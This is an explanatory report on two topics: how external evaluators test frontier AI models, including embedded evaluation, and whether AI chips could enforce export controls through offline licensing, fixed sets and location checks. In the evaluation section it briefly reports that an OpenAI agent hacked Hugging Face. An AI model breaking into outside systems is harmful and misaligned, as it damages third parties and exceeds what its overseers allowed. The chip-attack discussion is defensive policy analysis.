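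Irregular, a private evaluator, reached a more cautious conclusion about the earlier of the two models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 100% average success rate on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two evaluators used different targets and may define "hardened" differently, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But a government that had read only Irregular's report might have thought its well-defended networks were safer than AISI's test suggests. The taskforce was meant to supply shared definitions of terms like "hardened".

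### Six months of testing and embedded evaluators

The ASPIRE paper recommended at least six months of external scrutiny before release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for only four days, from 10 to 13 November 2026, even though OpenAI put the model in its "Critical" category. OpenAI launched the model within days, and AISI published its results about two weeks later, on 1 December. Other testers may have had longer, and AISI had months to prepare the range.

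Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. A six-month review of GPT-6.2 Astra that began on 10 November would have delayed its launch until May 2027. OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was setting benchmark records in September, so at that pace a company could have several newer models ready before the review ended. Few companies would accept such a delay unless the law also imposed it on their competitors.

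Embedded evaluation could make long scrutiny compatible with frequent releases. Outside evaluators would get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period, so they could start work long before a model was finished. ASPIRE also called for scrutiny throughout a model's life, and six months of scrutiny is much easier to fit in if most of it happens during development.

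Apollo Research also argues that tests of a final version come too late for some dangers. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test. Risks inside a company also depend on its monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by questioning the model alone.

Leaders of frontier AI companies committed to embedded evaluation in September 2026, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). GovAI recommends that embedded evaluation be continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate urgent findings. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings.

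The first results are modest. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo, one of the four, stands to gain from the approach it recommends. Its argument about timing may still be right, but its interest in the outcome is a good reason for someone other than evaluators and developers to set the terms.

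The AI Office has begun to consider those terms. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop on embedded evaluation for January 2027. Its draft questions include how long evaluators should stay at a company, when the company may delay or redact their reports, and whether a regulator should grade them.

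## Could AI chips enforce export rules themselves?

Governments enforce export controls mostly at the point of sale. Once an AI chip is abroad, officials depend on paperwork and occasional inspections to learn whether the buyer still has it. The January 2024 RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp, Smith and five others explores whether the chip itself could help enforce the rules. The paper's term for this is a hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM), meaning a function built into a chip or its firmware that reports or limits what the owner does with the chip.

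*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, had asked for technical ideas of this kind. The RAND paper's subtitle, about exempting items from the 3A090 and 4A090 controls, suggests that the paper was a response to that request. A chipmaker that built in the limits would gain customers, and the government would keep some control after the sale.

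RAND's catalogue entry, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, does not name the paper's two mechanisms, but later papers do. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) credit the RAND paper with proposing chip licensing and introducing the "fixed set". Petrie credits it with offline licensing and works out a detailed design. Smith wrote neither paper, and their designs may differ in places from what Smith and co-authors had in mind.

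The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had published a similar licensing proposal ten days before RAND. CNAS (2024) described a security module that would tie a chip's operation to a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically.

### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip works at full capacity only while it holds a valid digital licence. Petrie's version works like this:

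1. The chip's owner sends a regulator the chip's identity number. If the regulator approves, it issues a small file containing that number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work.
2. The regulator signs the file with a secret cryptographic key. The chip's firmware holds a matching public key, which can confirm the signature but cannot produce one.
3. When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence with a genuine signature, its own identity number and a higher licence number than any it has used before. It then records the licence as used.
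4. The chip counts down its allowance as it runs. At zero it stops and looks for another licence, and without one it refuses to compute.

The system is "offline" because the chip never has to contact the regulator. The owner could request licences by email and load them into a data centre with no internet connection. Petrie would let chipmakers distribute licences but not approve them, since a company might hesitate to cut off its own customers.

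O'Gara and colleagues take the mechanism's three parts from the RAND paper: a licence, a meter and a "throttling action", which slows or stops the chip. Kulp, Smith and their co-authors listed many things a meter could count, including running time, energy, arithmetic operations and data sent to memory. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the aim was only to switch chips on or off.

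A regulator could base a quota on a chip's maximum speed. For example, a chip that does 10^15 operations a second could do at most about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in thirty days (about 2.6 million seconds). A licence for that many operations would last a month at full speed and longer if the chip was sometimes idle.

Short licences give the regulator tighter control because a smuggled chip soon stops working, but a chip may be able to record only a limited number of them. One secure way to record used licences is to burn tiny fuses inside the chip, which may have only tens or hundreds to spare. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in under eight days. With 100 fuses and one licence per fuse, that chip would run out of fuses in about two years. Powering it off would use them up faster, because in Petrie's design the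 chip then loses the rest of its current licence. The regulator would have to issue longer licences or wait for chips with better memory.

O'Gara and colleagues point to a similar system already on the market, Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock certain features of chips they already own.

### Fixed sets

A fixed set is a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The manufacturer assembles the set. Each chip checks that its partners belong to it, and the chips shut down if they detect an unauthorised change.

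This limits training because developers train frontier models on thousands of chips at once, and those chips have to keep combining their results. If the chips can do this quickly only within small groups, adding more groups helps much less.

To illustrate how much the size of the group matters, suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, the level at which a US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report a model to the government. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice. The training time is the total number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips and each chip's actual speed.

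| Chips working together | Calculation | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 10^26 ÷ (256 × 0.4 × 10^15) | about 31 years |
| 25,000 | 10^26 ÷ (25,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) | about 116 days |

A fixed set needs no renewals, so a buyer would not depend on a regulator's continued goodwill. It also leaves the chips useful for small training runs and for running finished models. This is good for ordinary customers, but it means a fixed set does little about the harm someone could do with an existing model.

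The mechanism could also weaken with time. Researchers are getting better at training across slow connections, and O'Gara and colleagues expect that progress to weaken limits on connections more than it weakens licensing. Chips in large clusters also fail regularly, so a fixed set of chips needs a secure way to admit replacements. O'Gara and colleagues describe a more flexible alternative, a cap on how many chips can connect that a regulator could raise or lower, but it gives attackers another target.

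### Who might defeat these mechanisms?

Most chip security protects the owner from outsiders, but a HEM has to work when the owner is the adversary and has physical access to the chip. O'Gara and colleagues take three levels of threat from the CNAS proposal: owners who spend little on attacks and badly want to avoid detection, owners who will spend a lot but still want to avoid detection, and owners who will spend a great deal and don't mind being detected. A cloud company in a third country is probably at one of the first two levels, while a Chinese state laboratory could easily be at the third.

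Offline licensing also depends on keeping several secrets and components secure. Anyone who obtained the regulator's signing key could issue licences, and anyone who obtained the chipmaker's key could make altered firmware look official. The meter has to count accurately, and the memory that stores the chip's identity number and record of used licences has to resist changes to them. Petrie suggests several meters that check one another, packaging that shows signs of tampering, surprise inspections and rewards for researchers who report flaws.

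How well all this would hold up depends partly on whether the mechanism is in firmware or in the chip's physical design.

| | Firmware version | Hardware version |
|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | About a year, on Petrie's 2024 estimate | Two to four years |
| Chips covered | New chips, plus sold chips whose owners install an update | New chips only |
| Main cost | Writing and testing the software, then getting owners to install it | Redesigning the chip |
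| Strength | Open to physical attacks, though these may need expensive equipment | Better protected against physical attacks |

Both versions could use the same licences, so Petrie would start with firmware and replace it later. His case that existing chips could support this relies heavily on one passage in Nvidia's product brief for the H100, a widely used AI chip. The passage implies that the chip has the necessary security features, but doesn't state how much spare secure memory it has. The passage is a reason to try the idea, though a working prototype would be much better evidence.

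A lock on AI chips may be worthwhile even if it can be broken, because frontier training needs thousands of chips and an attack that takes a specialist several days per chip would be of little use to a smuggler. The serious danger is a software flaw, because an attacker who finds one can use it on every chip of that type.

### How feasible are they?

O'Gara and colleagues based their paper on a workshop in August 2024 with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They found that modern AI chips already measure many of the things a licence might count, and that the H100 can encrypt its traffic with the host computer, but that encrypting the faster links between chips would probably take extra hardware. They say research on licensing for AI hardware is at an early stage, and list how to verify licences across hundreds of thousands of chips as an open question.

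Physical protection is also difficult, because AI chips produce a lot of heat and a sealed case that keeps intruders out could make them harder to cool. Redesigning a chip takes years, during which manufacturers keep selling chips without these mechanisms. The authors therefore favour approaches that also work on existing hardware, which is an argument for firmware.

Their most important conclusion for the RAND proposal's exemption is that regulators might need extremely high confidence in a mechanism before relaxing existing export controls, and would probably still want other safeguards. A more realistic benefit is that reliable mechanisms could lead Washington not to extend controls to more countries. Chips for Malaysia, for example, are a much easier case than chips for China, where the most capable attackers are.

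### Objections from buyers, industry and privacy advocates

The most obvious objection is that foreign customers will see any such mechanism as a backdoor. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. An offline licence answers part of this worry, because it gives the regulator no remote access and needs to reveal little more than a chip's identity number. But under any design, the buyer would still own an expensive chip that stops working unless a US-approved authority keeps renewing its licence, because that is how the mechanism enforces the rules.

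Governments could also use the same power to halt AI development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) approvingly describes offline licensing as a "controllable pause button" for this purpose. That may reassure readers who worry about a dangerous model, but not those who worry about how governments would use it. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that too much central control could restrict legitimate business and personal freedom.

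Petrie suggests that several regulators, perhaps two thirds of an approved group, should have to sign each licence. This guards well against a stolen key. It does not protect owners from arbitrary refusals, and could make them more likely, because a large enough minority could block a licence. Letting any one regulator approve a licence would solve that problem, but a single stolen key would then be enough to issue one.

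A critic who writes as struct (2024) compares the approach in the RAND paper with digital rights management, the technology publishers use to restrict copying. This is a fair warning, since people have broken many such systems. The comparison applies less well to physical attacks, because an attacker has to modify each chip separately, while someone who cracks a film can share the copy with everyone.

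The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, fears that mandatory tracking will reduce export sales. Tiahrt (2026) makes a similar case in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* against adding chip rules to the annual defence bill. But three companies that develop location tracking told Congress they expect verification to bring faster approvals and larger orders, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying an NBC report. The companies admit that they would profit from the law.

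The best reply to the industry is to offer it something in return for adding security features. In December 2024, CNAS (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department define a set of these features and exempt chips that have them from new restrictions. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that BIS already has the legal authority to do this under a 2018 law, and that current controls are themselves conditional because they apply only above certain performance levels. The proposed exemption is close to the one in the RAND paper's subtitle. It would work only if chipmakers believed that a future administration would honor it.

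### Where US policy stands in December 2026

Congress is close to requiring a HEM, or something like one, though not either of RAND's two. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, concerns the location of chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three options in the draft: inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip itself. Only the last is clearly a hardware mechanism, so the law could pass without adding much new technology to chips.

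Location signals work by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the message left puts the chip within 100 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow the area. A slow reply proves little, but a regulator can treat it as suspicious. The method can tell Malaysia from mainland China, since its best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

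The industry association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, so his account alone isn't strong evidence, but Nvidia's own actions support it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the US, newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software covers more than 100,000 chips and judges their location partly from signal delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will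 start.

Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had not knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that Nvidia was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, after Megaspeed blocked some efforts to inspect shipments. Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The episode is still a good argument for offline licensing, because a regulator could refuse to renew the licences of any owner who blocked inspections.

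The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed the same day to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the bills needed to join the package, which Congress still has to pass. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. Beijing had denounced all three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

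Location checks leave a large gap because a Chinese company can rent a chip that never leaves Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access a path of least resistance around the controls. The AI Overwatch Act and Commerce Department rules both address remote access. A licensing system could help only if the regulator knew who was renting the chip as well as who owned it.

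The US has been allowing sales of somewhat older chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips out of 3.4 million that companies asked to send, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. The records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of these chips in its latest quarter, but Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reports that it has since stopped shipping them.

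These sales were the closest yet to a test of RAND's bargain, but Washington relied mainly on promises. Applicants had to certify that they met a list of conditions, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), and the Institute for Security and Technology considers the H200 requirements difficult to audit and enforce. Fixed sets would have limited the training runs buyers could do. If Tencent's 150,000 chips each did 10^15 operations a second at 40% utilisation, a single cluster of them could finish a 10^26-operation training run in about 19 days. If the chips were confined to sets of 256, each set would need 31 years, unless Tencent found a way to train across the slow connections between sets.
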